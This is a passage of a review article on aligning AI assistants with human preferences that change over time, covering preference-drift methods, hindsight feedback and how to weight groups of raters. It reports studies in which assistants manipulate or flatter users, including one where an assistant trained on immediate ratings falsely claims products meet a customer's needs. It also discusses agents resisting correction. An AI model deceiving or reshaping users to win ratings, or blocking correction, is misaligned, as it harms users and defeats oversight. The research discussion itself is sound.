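Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Diana's case has the same numbers, states, actions and transitions as Bob's, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no such rule can be correct in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that this view is right, since Diana may have good reason to want some peace.

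A critic could reply that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out how they differ. Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana doesn't, and she may have bought the trainer for this purpose. The reply is fair, and in a simple case a developer could add the missing facts. But someone must first decide that truth or consent matters, using the sort of philosophical tests applied earlier to the short-story writer. It would also be very hard to list all such facts in advance for a system that millions of people use for every kind of task.

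Better mathematics wouldn't remove the need to choose which version of a person to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, they can turn any DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP by recording the full history in the state and giving the whole reward at the end. Standard training methods then apply in principle. Choosing the objective remains difficult even under the model's generous assumption that we know every version's reward function and how each action changes the person.

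### What later work adds

The most direct successor is *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too conservative to be useful because it would often recommend inaction, and they think influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In their model, the system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole interaction, with limits on how it may change her along the way.

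It also describes the person in more detail, separating beliefs from preferences and dividing preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values. One constraint limits conflict between the layers, so that an assistant can't satisfy someone's cravings by undermining her commitments. Another limits how much she would regret the whole course of events, looking back from the end.

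Neither of these constraints would necessarily protect Bob. As a wholehearted conspiracy theorist, he may have little inner conflict, and he doesn't regret his conversion. Looking back from the end also has the same weakness as final reward, since the system may have produced the person who approves. Kanwal and Tran's other aims, which include keeping beliefs accurate and limiting manipulation, would have to protect him. Separating beliefs from preferences is the most useful change because it lets a developer treat Bob and Diana differently. But someone still has to set the limits, and Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point without testing it on people.

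Other recent work allows preferences to change but leaves out the system's part in changing them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant learns to help a person whose preferences may differ from one round to the next, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so the assistant cannot affect it. That assumption may suit a tool whose users change for reasons of their own, but it rules out Bob's problem.

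*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds broad support for systems that respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of relying on a snapshot of preferences. Responding to these changes would reduce lock-in, but a system that follows every gradual change will also follow the ones it caused. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with judgments about who should receive a kidney, distinguishes changes that a system should follow from changes it should ignore. The system should use people's later decisions if they reflect more thought, but the developer should keep asking if people's views are still forming.

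*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a more technical answer to lock-in by showing how to construct goals that let a developer correct an AI agent. An agent with such a goal has the same best actions whether or not an update sent through the proper channel would take effect, so it gains nothing by blocking one. A developer who discovered that Bob's recorded preferences were out of date could then replace them without resistance. The method wouldn't help if the system had already made Bob a contented conspiracy theorist, because he would ask for more of the same in his new feedback.

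## How can training allow for feedback that changes over time?

Comparisons collected over a year may record preferences that have since changed. Ordinary training gives every comparison the same weight and treats conflicts between old and new ones as noise. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but each assumes a particular reason why ratings differ and can do damage when that assumption is wrong.

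### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount older comparisons. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score can change with the date. The developer divides past data into time steps, numbered up to T − 1, and wants scores for the present step, T. Training minimises this loss:

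Loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sum runs over all comparisons, t is the step in which the rater made each one, r is the present score and σ is the logistic function. This is the ordinary loss except for the factor containing γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that gives older comparisons less influence. As in ordinary DPO, the developer needs no separate reward model.

With a discount of 0.95, a comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, one from 20 steps earlier has 0.36, and one from 50 steps earlier has 0.08. Over a long history the weights add up to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 steps' worth of data, so the method has an effective memory of about 20 steps. Older steps still count, however. In a dataset of 100 steps, the latest 20 carry about 65% of the total weight.

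Suppose raters choose style A over style B 70% of the time for 80 steps, then only 20% of the time for the last 20. With equal weights, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than B. With a discount of 0.95 per step, A wins 38% of the weighted comparisons and scores 0.50 lower. B now correctly scores higher, but the raters' current preference implies a difference of 1.39, so the old data still has a large effect. A discount of 0.8 would give a difference of 1.35 but cut the effective memory to five steps, leaving fewer comparisons to average out chance.

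This trade-off also appears in the theory. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the trained assistant can lose by learning from drifting preferences. Halving that limit takes about 16 times as much data, while standard methods need four times as much when preferences stay fixed. They also derive a formula for the best discount, but to use it, the developer must know in advance how far preferences could drift in total.

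### Tests with artificial drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, using datasets to which they had added drift. One dataset used survey answers about global issues. Its labels followed American opinion for the first 33 time steps, shifted gradually over the next 33, and then followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. On new questions, NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference.

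In another test, one existing reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and a different one supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage was largest when the two models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late. In some conditions it beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20%. It does better in these cases because it gives recent labels more weight. If every label reverses at step 81 of 100, 80% of the labels are out of date, but a discount of 0.95 per step puts most of the weight on the remaining 20%.

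NS-DPO also led by more than 10% when the labels shifted gradually between rewarding helpfulness and rewarding safety. When the labels did not drift, it matched ordinary DPO. A simpler method that ignores everything before a chosen date performed about as well in a small synthetic test, but it took longer to train and depended more on choosing the right cut-off.

In all of these tests, the correct answers came from the newest preferences, so the results show that NS-DPO can follow a change, but not that following it is a good idea. No one in the data changed their mind either, since the German opinions came from Germans, not from Americans who had reconsidered.

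Later methods handle more complicated patterns of drift, again in simulation. *PEARL* (2026) deals with cases where only some users' preferences change. In one test, 75% of the simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. By the tenth round, PEARL scored 3.6 points higher than a method that always chose the option that looked best at the time, because it had spent the early rounds exploring.

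*PREFER* (2026), which summarises reviews for individual users, followed a simulated user whose interest moved from one topic to another. Its estimates lagged behind the change because feedback arrived only after each summary. The version that chose its material partly at random recovered better. A system that shows people only what they liked before gets little evidence that their interests have changed.

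### When the assistant caused the change

NS-DPO assumes that preferences change for reasons outside the system. Son and colleagues mention new information, social trends and changes in who is answering. If people have learned something since last year, or the world has changed, their latest comparisons are usually the better guide. But the method treats the newest preferences as the true ones even if the assistant itself produced them.

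The short-story writer wanted frank criticism in January but preferred a flattering assistant by June. If the developer retrains his assistant every week and counts each week as a step, comparisons the writer made 22 weeks earlier have a weight of 0.32 at the end of June, and 0.07 once they are a year old. Meanwhile, the flattering assistant keeps influencing his new comparisons. His original request for criticism is the main evidence that the assistant changed him, and the discount gradually removes it.

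The length of a step also matters. If each day counted as a step, the writer's January comparisons would have almost no weight by June. Son and colleagues got stable results in the synthetic test over a wide range of discounts, but a developer could not use accuracy on the latest labels to determine how long his January request should count.

Son and colleagues relate their approach to two of Carroll and colleagues' rules. It resembles privileged reward because it treats present preferences as the most important. It also resembles initial reward because future users will receive an assistant trained on their past preferences. The assistant therefore has less incentive to influence users than if it were trained to maximise a person's scores over many months. But a developer who repeats the process with fresh labels could reinforce a change in users' preferences that earlier versions of the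 assistant began.

Discounting labels by date also doesn't separate status-quo raters from experienced ones, because a new label can come from someone trying style B for the first time and an old one from someone who had already lived with both styles. If both groups keep labelling at a steady rate, the discount doesn't change each group's share of the total weight, so the fitted scores stay the same. If the developer has recently hired a larger share of experienced raters, NS-DPO will treat the change in recruitment as a change in preferences.

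### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Some people give a decent answer 60 out of 100 and others give the same answer 85. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits by fitting a simple formula to each person's ratings:

rating = slope × reward-model score + offset + random error

The offset shows how generous a rater generally is, and the slope shows how far apart she puts good and bad answers. Both estimates would be unreliable for a rater with only a few ratings, so PEBS uses shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimates towards the average across raters. The weight on her own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty in her estimate.

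Suppose the average offset is 60 and the estimate from one rater's own ratings is 80. If τ² and V are equal, the weight on her estimate is one half and PEBS uses 70. If she provides four times as many ratings, V falls to about a quarter of its former value, the weight rises to 0.8 and PEBS uses 76.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM. Using one slope and one offset for everyone gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points on the 100-point scale, and PEBS reduced it by 8.6%, to 23.3. Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets. The method did worse than treating everyone alike when a person had given about three ratings, and began to help at about five.

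PEBS adjusts the shared reward model's scores for each rater, but as long as a rater's slope is positive, the answer with the higher score still gets the higher predicted rating. Raj proves this and finds that accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred is 68.3% with or without the individual corrections.

This is a serious limitation when raters on a panel have had different amounts of exposure. In the invented 70/30 panel, the shared reward model scores style A higher. PEBS could adjust for experienced raters being stricter or using more of the scale, but it would still predict that they prefer A. They actually choose B 80% of the time, and PEBS would treat this real disagreement as prediction error. A negative slope for a rater could reverse the prediction, but it would also reverse the predicted ranking of every other pair of answers for that rater. Only one of the 1,394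 people had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero.

Shrinkage can also hide unusual raters. It improved predictions for 72% of people and made them worse for 28%. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter. If a developer has only a few ratings from each experienced rater, shrinkage will move the estimates for those raters towards those of the status-quo majority.

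PEBS is better suited to scale recalibration. The traveller who began rating plain hotels two points lower after a stay somewhere grand needs a new offset rather than new preferences. But PEBS fits one offset per person, so it would average her earlier and later habits. If she gave enough ratings in both periods, a developer could fit each period separately.

Raj also fitted the formula to each person's earlier ratings in PRISM and tested it on their later ones. The improvement was 7.6%, only slightly less than before. But the ratings span only a month, so this doesn't show that people use a scale the same way after half a year with a new assistant.

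### Learning from a few of a person's choices

A reward model could instead infer each person's preferences from a handful of examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The transformer receives several comparisons that one person has made and has to predict that person's next choice. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. When a new kind of rater appears, the developer supplies new examples instead of retraining the model.

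Sun and colleagues prove that if a simplified one-layer transformer is given only which answer each person chose, its predictions will be wrong for some people whose preferences differ from those in training, even with unlimited examples. Choices become less informative as preferences get stronger, because the probability of choosing the favourite levels off near 100%. The transformer applies one fixed linear correction, which can't account for this levelling off for all raters at once.

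The proof shows a limit on only one way of interpreting the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, score differences can be calculated from choice frequencies. For example, a 70% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.85. A method that fits the formula separately to enough of one person's choices could therefore recover that person's scores.

To solve the problem, Sun and colleagues add response time. They use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Firm preferences lead to faster decisions, so time reveals how strong a preference is:

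score difference = ½ × average choice / average response time

Here a choice counts as 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Someone with no preference takes 0.25 of the model's time units to choose, on average. Someone who picks one answer 80% of the time takes about 0.22, only 13% less. A developer would therefore need many timed choices to measure a preference accurately.

In simulations, including response time raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69% to 88% for a new kind of rater, but accuracy fell slightly for the kinds the model had already seen. On data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, including response time raised accuracy from 63% to 71% for people unlike those in training, with 16 examples per prediction.

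This method is the best suited, of those that adjust for differences between raters, to preserve a real gap in preferences between status-quo and experienced raters. Given examples from each group, it could predict that one prefers style A and the other style B. It doesn't determine which prediction should guide an assistant that serves both groups. It also assumes that all of a rater's examples reflect one fixed set of preferences, so combining her January and June choices could produce a blend of preferences she never held.

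Exposure could also distort response times. The annotators in Markiewicz and colleagues' study worked faster in their second round, as people usually do with practice. Because this method treats faster responses as stronger preferences, it could exaggerate the views of experienced raters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably, and suggest looking for other signals of how much people care.

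### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Developers can also drop raters who contradict themselves, or give their labels less weight. This assumes that raters are inconsistent because they are careless or have no settled view. Both are common, but a rater who has learned something will also contradict her earlier answers.

In the 70/30 panel, a status-quo rater who picks style A 70% of the time will give the same answer twice in 58% of repeats. An experienced rater who picks it 20% of the time will do so in 68%, so a filter based on repeats would slightly favour experienced raters because their preferences are firmer. But if a status-quo rater uses style B for six months and adopts the experienced raters' view, her answers before and after will agree only 38% of the time. A filter based on repeats six months apart would therefore remove the people whose preferences had changed most, including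 those who had discovered a mistake.

The 38% figure may also be a sign of change. If a rater's chance of picking A stays the same, she will agree with herself at least half the time on average, however uncertain she is, so agreement reliably below 50% means that something has changed between the two dates. A developer could therefore measure consistency by repeating questions a few days apart and look for change by repeating them after a longer gap, without penalising raters whose answers differ after the longer gap.

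*Moral Change or Noise?* shows how hard it is to separate the causes in real data. In the study, 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 choices, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario.

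These changes were partly systematic. People were less consistent when a choice was difficult for them and when they took more of the patients' characteristics into account. They also tended to be less consistent when they took longer to decide. Dropping the least consistent people would remove some of those who were thinking hardest about the trade-offs. It would also make a trained model look more accurate, because prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

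A consistency filter would miss other changes. For 49 participants, answers to the repeated scenarios stayed fairly steady while the pattern of their other choices shifted between sessions. Some people also came to rely on fewer characteristics over time, perhaps because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends reweighting labels when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate errors when it is random, but says that choices alone can't show which has happened.

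One such method keeps every label but assumes that a known share are accidental reversals. This can further reduce the influence of a real minority. In the 70/30 panel, A wins 55% of the labels and has a lead of 0.20. If the developer assumes that 30% of labels are mistakes, the estimated true share for A rises to 62.5% and its lead to 0.51. The method treats the experienced raters' disagreement as error, so the correction strengthens the view they reject.

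### Letting people judge the outcome

The methods so far change how training uses ratings, while hindsight simulation changes what people know when they rate. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people often judge advice by how well they expect it to turn out, and that the assistant can influence those expectations. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and the assistant falsely says that a 4K model meets her needs. She leaves happy and gives the assistant a high rating, which trains it to make such false claims again.

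Liang and colleagues define a person's utility, U, as the total value of what happens after the conversation, with later events counting for less. It depends on her preferences, θ, and on the real state of the world, s, such as the television's resolution. They then distinguish two ways to estimate it:

Foresight value = the average of U(s; θ), with s drawn from what the person believes after the conversation

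Hindsight value = the average of U(s; θ), with s drawn from a world model

A world model is a system that predicts what will happen, in this case another language model. An assistant can raise foresight value by making the shopper too optimistic, but this doesn't raise hindsight value as long as the world model isn't given what the assistant said about the product. To raise hindsight value, the assistant has to recommend something that will suit her.

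Hindsight feedback is a judgment given after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences of following an AI's output. In training, a simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The evaluator gives feedback only after the world model reveals an outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the user wanted. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns some of the relevant facts, and with oracle hindsight, all of them.

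### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten types of product. In each conversation, the assistant had sometimes incomplete information on the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the features. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes.

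True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed to meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have met the requirement scored 0.67. Satisfaction ranged from −1 to 1.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after reinforcement learning. In the last row, the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

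| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell. By the end of training, satisfaction was almost perfect, yet at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, because only such a purchase produces a negative score. In one conversation, this assistant said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the three products had it.

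DPO gave a similar result, though immediate feedback did less damage, with true utility of −0.51. The pattern also appeared with simulated restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Training on shopping alone affected honesty elsewhere. On tests for made-up information, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

### Two hundred shoppers

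The simulated customers might not have behaved like real ones, so Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. They gave each person a requirement and assigned them to an assistant trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

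| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, the two assistants seemed equally good to them, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. After they learned it, the rating for the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while the honest assistant's rating hardly changed.

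This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality. But the participants were assigned a requirement and learned at once whether the product met it. They didn't live with a television for six months, so the study can't show whether someone would stop caring about 8K resolution or become attached to what they had bought.

### Better forecasts, the same values

Both of Liang and colleagues' definitions use the same θ, so they hold the shopper's values fixed. She wants 8K resolution before the conversation, after it and when she learns what she bought. Hindsight corrects only her forecast of what she will get. It is therefore the right remedy for the tenant who chose a flat without knowing about the noisy bar. It would also help the short-story writer if simulated rejection letters showed him that praise wasn't improving his work.

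Showing raters simulated outcomes doesn't settle what to do if the user's values, θ, change. Suppose a simulation shows that after a year with a chatbot companion, a user will want fewer friends and be content with that. A rater who sees this outcome still has to decide whether to judge it by the user's present values or her later ones. Longer and more accurate simulations would describe the change in more detail but wouldn't resolve that choice. If the developer asked the future user for the rating, the assistant could again get a better rating by changing what she wants.

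The world model can also make mistakes. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to exploit errors that don't depend on what it says. These errors could still push training in the wrong direction. Healthy people often underestimate how well patients adapt to illness, and a world model trained on their writing might do the same. Its simulations could then teach an assistant to steer people away from changes they would have handled well.

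Hindsight could remove the part of the disagreement between status-quo and experienced raters that comes from mistaken expectations, and leave the rest. Suppose status-quo raters, who prefer style A 70% of the time, see realistic simulations of what happens to people who use style B for months. If they then prefer A only 25% of the time, most of their disagreement with experienced raters was probably about the facts. If the figure stays near 70%, a difference in taste, attachment or values becomes more likely, although the simulations may also have left out what people learn by using B themselves.

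Real outcomes would help check the simulated ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting feedback over longer periods, combining people's later reflections with data about their behaviour. It argues that a judgment made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences arrive later. For instance, a person who followed an assistant's career advice could rate it again after three months in the new job. That rating would reflect how the advice turned out, but the job may have changed the person giving it.

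### What a dataset has to record

Most of these methods need more information than the standard record of a preferred and a rejected answer. NS-DPO needs the date of each comparison. PEBS needs a record of which ratings came from the same person, and in-context adaptation needs several choices from one person, preferably with response times. A consistency filter needs repeated items, and hindsight feedback needs a link between a later judgment and the original advice.

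The most basic requirement is to identify each rater consistently over time, because otherwise a developer can't tell whether people changed or different people answered. A code that stays the same across sessions is enough to connect a rater's labels without using a name. A long history attached to a code may still reveal who the rater is, so it needs protection.

Dates put those labels in order, but a developer also needs each rater's exposure history to know what happened in between. This history should include which assistants she used, for how long, how recently, and whether she chose them or was assigned them. In the earlier example, it would show that a rater preferred A in January, used B almost daily for six months and preferred B in June. It should also include the version of the assistant and whether the developer had trained it on her earlier feedback. If preferences move towards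 B only among people assigned to B, using it probably contributed to the change.

Asking raters to judge the same items again, after both short and long intervals, is the only direct way to see whether their answers have changed. The developer should keep the wording and instructions the same and vary the order of the two responses being compared.

*Moral Change or Noise?* also recommends collecting people's reasons for their choices. If a rater writes in June that she switched because the short answers were easier to check, the developer can test that claim. The Stockholm surveys showed that people's explanations of their own changes are unreliable, so it would help to ask for reasons in January too, before she knows what she will prefer later.

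## How should experienced and status-quo raters be weighted against each other?

A developer who has recorded each rater's exposure still has to decide how much each group's labels should count. Return to the invented panel, now with 1,000 people. Of these, 700 have used only style A and prefer the new style B 30% of the time, while 300 have used both and prefer B 80% of the time. If the experienced raters hold a share w of the total weight, then:

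Support for B = 0.3 + 0.5w

B wins when w is above 0.4. The table shows what six possible rules would do with this panel.

| Rule | Support for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 45% | Keep A |
| Experienced raters only | 80% | Switch to B |
| Preferences from before exposure only | 30%, if experienced raters once thought like the rest | Keep A |
| Change only where both groups accept it | 30% and 80% | Keep A |
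| Panel informed by experienced people | Depends on what the panel learns | Switch if status-quo support rises above about 37% |
| Separate models | No single figure needed | Offer both |

### Knowing more and having a say

A developer might give a rater more weight because she knows more, or because she has a stronger claim to a say. Helgesson and colleagues found that people often confuse these two reasons in the debate about how to value illness.

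In *Are preferences over health states informed?*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017) distinguish between the consequences of an illness, which are matters of fact, and how much each consequence matters, which is a value judgment. Similarly, how often style B forces people to ask a follow-up question is a fact, but how much a status-quo rater would mind asking is up to her.

Karimi and colleagues also tested whether inexperienced judges know how health affects people's lives. They asked 62 members of the public how six health states would affect five parts of life, such as independence and relationships, and compared the answers with reports from 8,022 people in six countries, most of whom had an illness. The public's rankings differed from the reported experience in 8 of 75 pairwise comparisons. However, 40 of the 75 were easy, because one state was at least as good as the other in every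 respect. The public was wrong on 23% of the other 35. For example, it expected moderate trouble with walking to be worse than moderate trouble with everyday activities, but the reports indicated the opposite.

The public sample was small and unusually well educated, but a developer could use the same method. If status-quo raters accurately predicted how B affected the people who used it, the developer would have little reason to discount their 30% support as uninformed.

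### One person, one vote

The case for equal votes is that everyone affected by the assistant has the same claim to consideration. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who didn't know which member of society she would be should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so weight everyone equally.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Anonymity, one of the theory's standard conditions, requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so no one can be given extra weight. Conitzer and colleagues think AI developers might have reason to depart from this condition, because some evaluators have more experience and others have influenced each other, so their judgments aren't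 independent. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply.

Equal voting has a weakness, because it gives a guess as much weight as knowledge. If each panel member casts one vote, A gets 550 votes, 490 of them from people who have never lived with B.

Pooling labels gives more weight to people who supply more of them. If each experienced rater supplies four labels for every one from a status-quo rater, w rises from 0.3 to 0.63 and support for B rises to 62%. The heaviest users would then decide the result, even though no one chose to favour them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that unrepresentative contractors can also skew the result.

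A developer doesn't have to correct every imbalance. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), anonymous pooling distorts welfare where the training data misrepresents people's views and those views also matter once the system is in use. If both groups like the same recipes, it makes little difference which group supplies the recipe labels.

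Giving every rater an equal vote also doesn't settle which result is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's scores ranks the first higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Applying such a rule takes more than one comparison per person, though two can be enough under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

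### Experienced raters only

A rule that favors experienced raters follows Mill in trusting people who know both options. Its clearest failure is that people who try something and dislike it tend to leave, so a survey of current users misses them.

Suppose the 300 experienced raters are all still using B, but 750 people originally tried it. Only 40% stayed. The 450 who left no longer rate anything, but if the developer asked them, they would prefer B 30% of the time. Support among everyone who tried B is therefore:

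0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

What looked like a landslide is a tie. Adding the leavers to the one-person-one-vote count lowers support for B from 45% to 40%.

The correction also reduces the apparent effect of experience. Comparing stayers with status-quo raters suggests that using B raises support for it by 50 percentage points. Including the leavers cuts the difference to 20 points, and even that may be too high because people who volunteer to try a new style probably already like the idea of it. If the 750 preferred B 50% of the time before they started, using it didn't change their average preference and only separated those who liked it from those who didn't.

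Leavers' ratings also have problems, since some may have left because of the price or a new job, and others may have forgotten what B was like. But if unhappy users can quit, excluding leavers makes any product seem well liked by the people who have tried it.

One argument in the health debate is based on what people would choose if they didn't know how healthy they would be. A status-quo user whose developer is about to switch her to B is in a similar position, because she doesn't know whether she would want to stay with it. If she resembles the people who tried B, she should be interested in the 50% figure.

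Conitzer and colleagues worry that someone could use "corrections" for bias to remove inconvenient feedback. Here, a developer who wants to launch B can call the status-quo raters uninformed, and one who wants to avoid the expense can say the experienced raters have merely adapted. Publishing the weights before collecting the labels would make it harder to discount either group for convenience.

### Waiting for agreement

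Counting only preferences from before exposure to B prevents B from gaining approval by changing raters' values. But like initial reward, this rule ignores everything people learn by using B, and it doesn't correct for A's influence on status-quo raters.

Requiring both groups to accept a change is more even-handed. Status-quo raters might be too attached to the old style and experienced raters to the new one, but this rule doesn't depend on knowing which group is biased, because a change needs support from both. The rule resembles ParetoUD, with groups of raters in place of versions of one person.

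In the example, the status-quo raters block a switch to B. If B had been the current style, the same labels would have kept it, because experienced raters prefer A only 20% of the time. The rule works better on narrower questions. The two groups might agree that B is better for explaining a tax form and disagree only about personal advice. The developer could then switch to B for tax forms and keep A for personal advice.

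A veto is easier to defend when it protects more than personal taste. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. The developer might still let copyright holders refuse, out of respect for their claim to the work. A status-quo rater has a similar claim if she objects to an assistant passing on her private messages, but not if she finds B's paragraphs too long.

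A developer who adopts this rule also has to check that the trained reward model follows it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers. The model uses the same few parameters to fit every comparison, so fitting the others may make it get a unanimous one wrong.

### An informed panel

A developer could tell the status-quo raters what the experienced raters learned and then count everyone equally, instead of giving experienced raters more votes. Ordinary people seem to like this idea. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, held six focus groups with 30 UK adults and showed them how patients' accounts of illness differed from the public's expectations. Most participants considered the patients more accurate, and many were surprised that the UK relied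 on the public's answers. They generally wanted researchers to inform the public but not to influence it.

In the invented panel, B would win an equal vote if its status-quo support rose only from 30% to just over 37%. The choice of informants could easily produce that rise. If the developer picks only people who stayed with B, the briefing will be biased in B's favor. A random sample of everyone who tried B would include more people who left it than people who stayed.

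Even a fair briefing may not convey what months of use are like. Participants in Powell and colleagues' study disagreed about which material would help people empathise and which would manipulate them. They also differed in how willing they were to change their answers after seeing the patients' answers, even though they regarded the patients as more accurate. Reluctance to change may be stubbornness, but it may also arise because learning what an illness does is different from adopting someone else's view of how much it matters.

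One participant suggested a compromise that gave 50% of the weight to the public, 25% to patients and 25% to carers and relatives. If the panel is weighted this way, status-quo and experienced raters together contribute 35 points of support for B. The third group, people who live or work with the users, would then decide the outcome, because B wins only if more than 60% of them favour it.

### Separate models

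If the developer gives everyone A, people get the style they would have chosen 55% of the time. Giving everyone B lowers this to 45%. Giving A to the status-quo raters and B to the experienced raters raises it to 73%, without anyone having to decide whose taste is better. Letting individuals choose could raise it further.

Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems for different groups to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. They note that splitting may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may come into conflict.

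When exposure changes preferences, the main drawback of personalisation is that people can't make an informed choice about a style they have never tried. Most status-quo users may keep A because it is the default, and personal models trained on their choices would then keep giving them A. Halpern and colleagues mention the related worry that personalisation narrows what people see and reinforces their existing views. They also describe systems that sample from several models or show several answers at once. Either would occasionally show status-quo users B, but with much less exposure than months of use would provide.

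Each model also needs its own rule for combining labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pluralistic methods change who is in the electorate but don't by themselves fix the faults of the voting rule. Among the status-quo raters, the 30% who support B would still lose. Prompting one reward model to judge on behalf of a particular group would be simpler, but it has worked poorly so far. When Elle tried this with open reward models, it didn't overcome their existing biases.

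### People who don't use the assistant

Letting users choose leaves out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. Suppose emails in style B are longer but save the user five minutes each. If ten colleagues each need an extra minute to read one, together they lose more time than the user saves. Every user, experienced or not, could still sincerely prefer B.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which serves the operator's goals, from social alignment, which serves society's goals. The two differ mainly in how they treat effects on other people. A reward model trained only on users' labels reflects those effects only as far as users notice and care about them.

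One argument about health valuations is that taxpayers should decide them because they fund the health service. By the same reasoning, subscribers could claim a larger say in how a company designs its assistant. Paying gives them a reason to expect good service, but no authority over how the assistant affects people who never bought it. If a public school buys the assistant, the argument supports giving taxpayers a say, whether or not they use AI.

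Another argument for favouring the public is that patients have a vested interest in getting treatments funded. Experienced users can have a vested interest too, for instance if they have built their working routines around B, and so can a translator who loses work to it. Such a stake is a reason to check people's factual claims, but it may also be why they deserve a hearing. The translator may be a biased judge of B's translations and still have a strong claim to a say in how companies use them.

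People with a stake in the outcome might also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Honest scores would average 5, but by reporting 0 she can pull the average down to 4, closer to her own view. The median is 6 either way, so using medians would remove this incentive when raters give scores, as long as each rater only wants the result to be close to her own score.

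A more direct reason to include non-users comes from welfare economics, which holds that a decision should reflect the preferences of everyone who gains or loses by it. In the health debate, some people use this principle to argue for using patients' preferences, since patients gain or lose most from treatment. Others reply that anyone may need treatment later, so today's patients aren't the only people affected. An assistant likewise affects people besides its current users. These include future users and, when a sycophantic chatbot encourages a user's quarrel with a friend, that friend.

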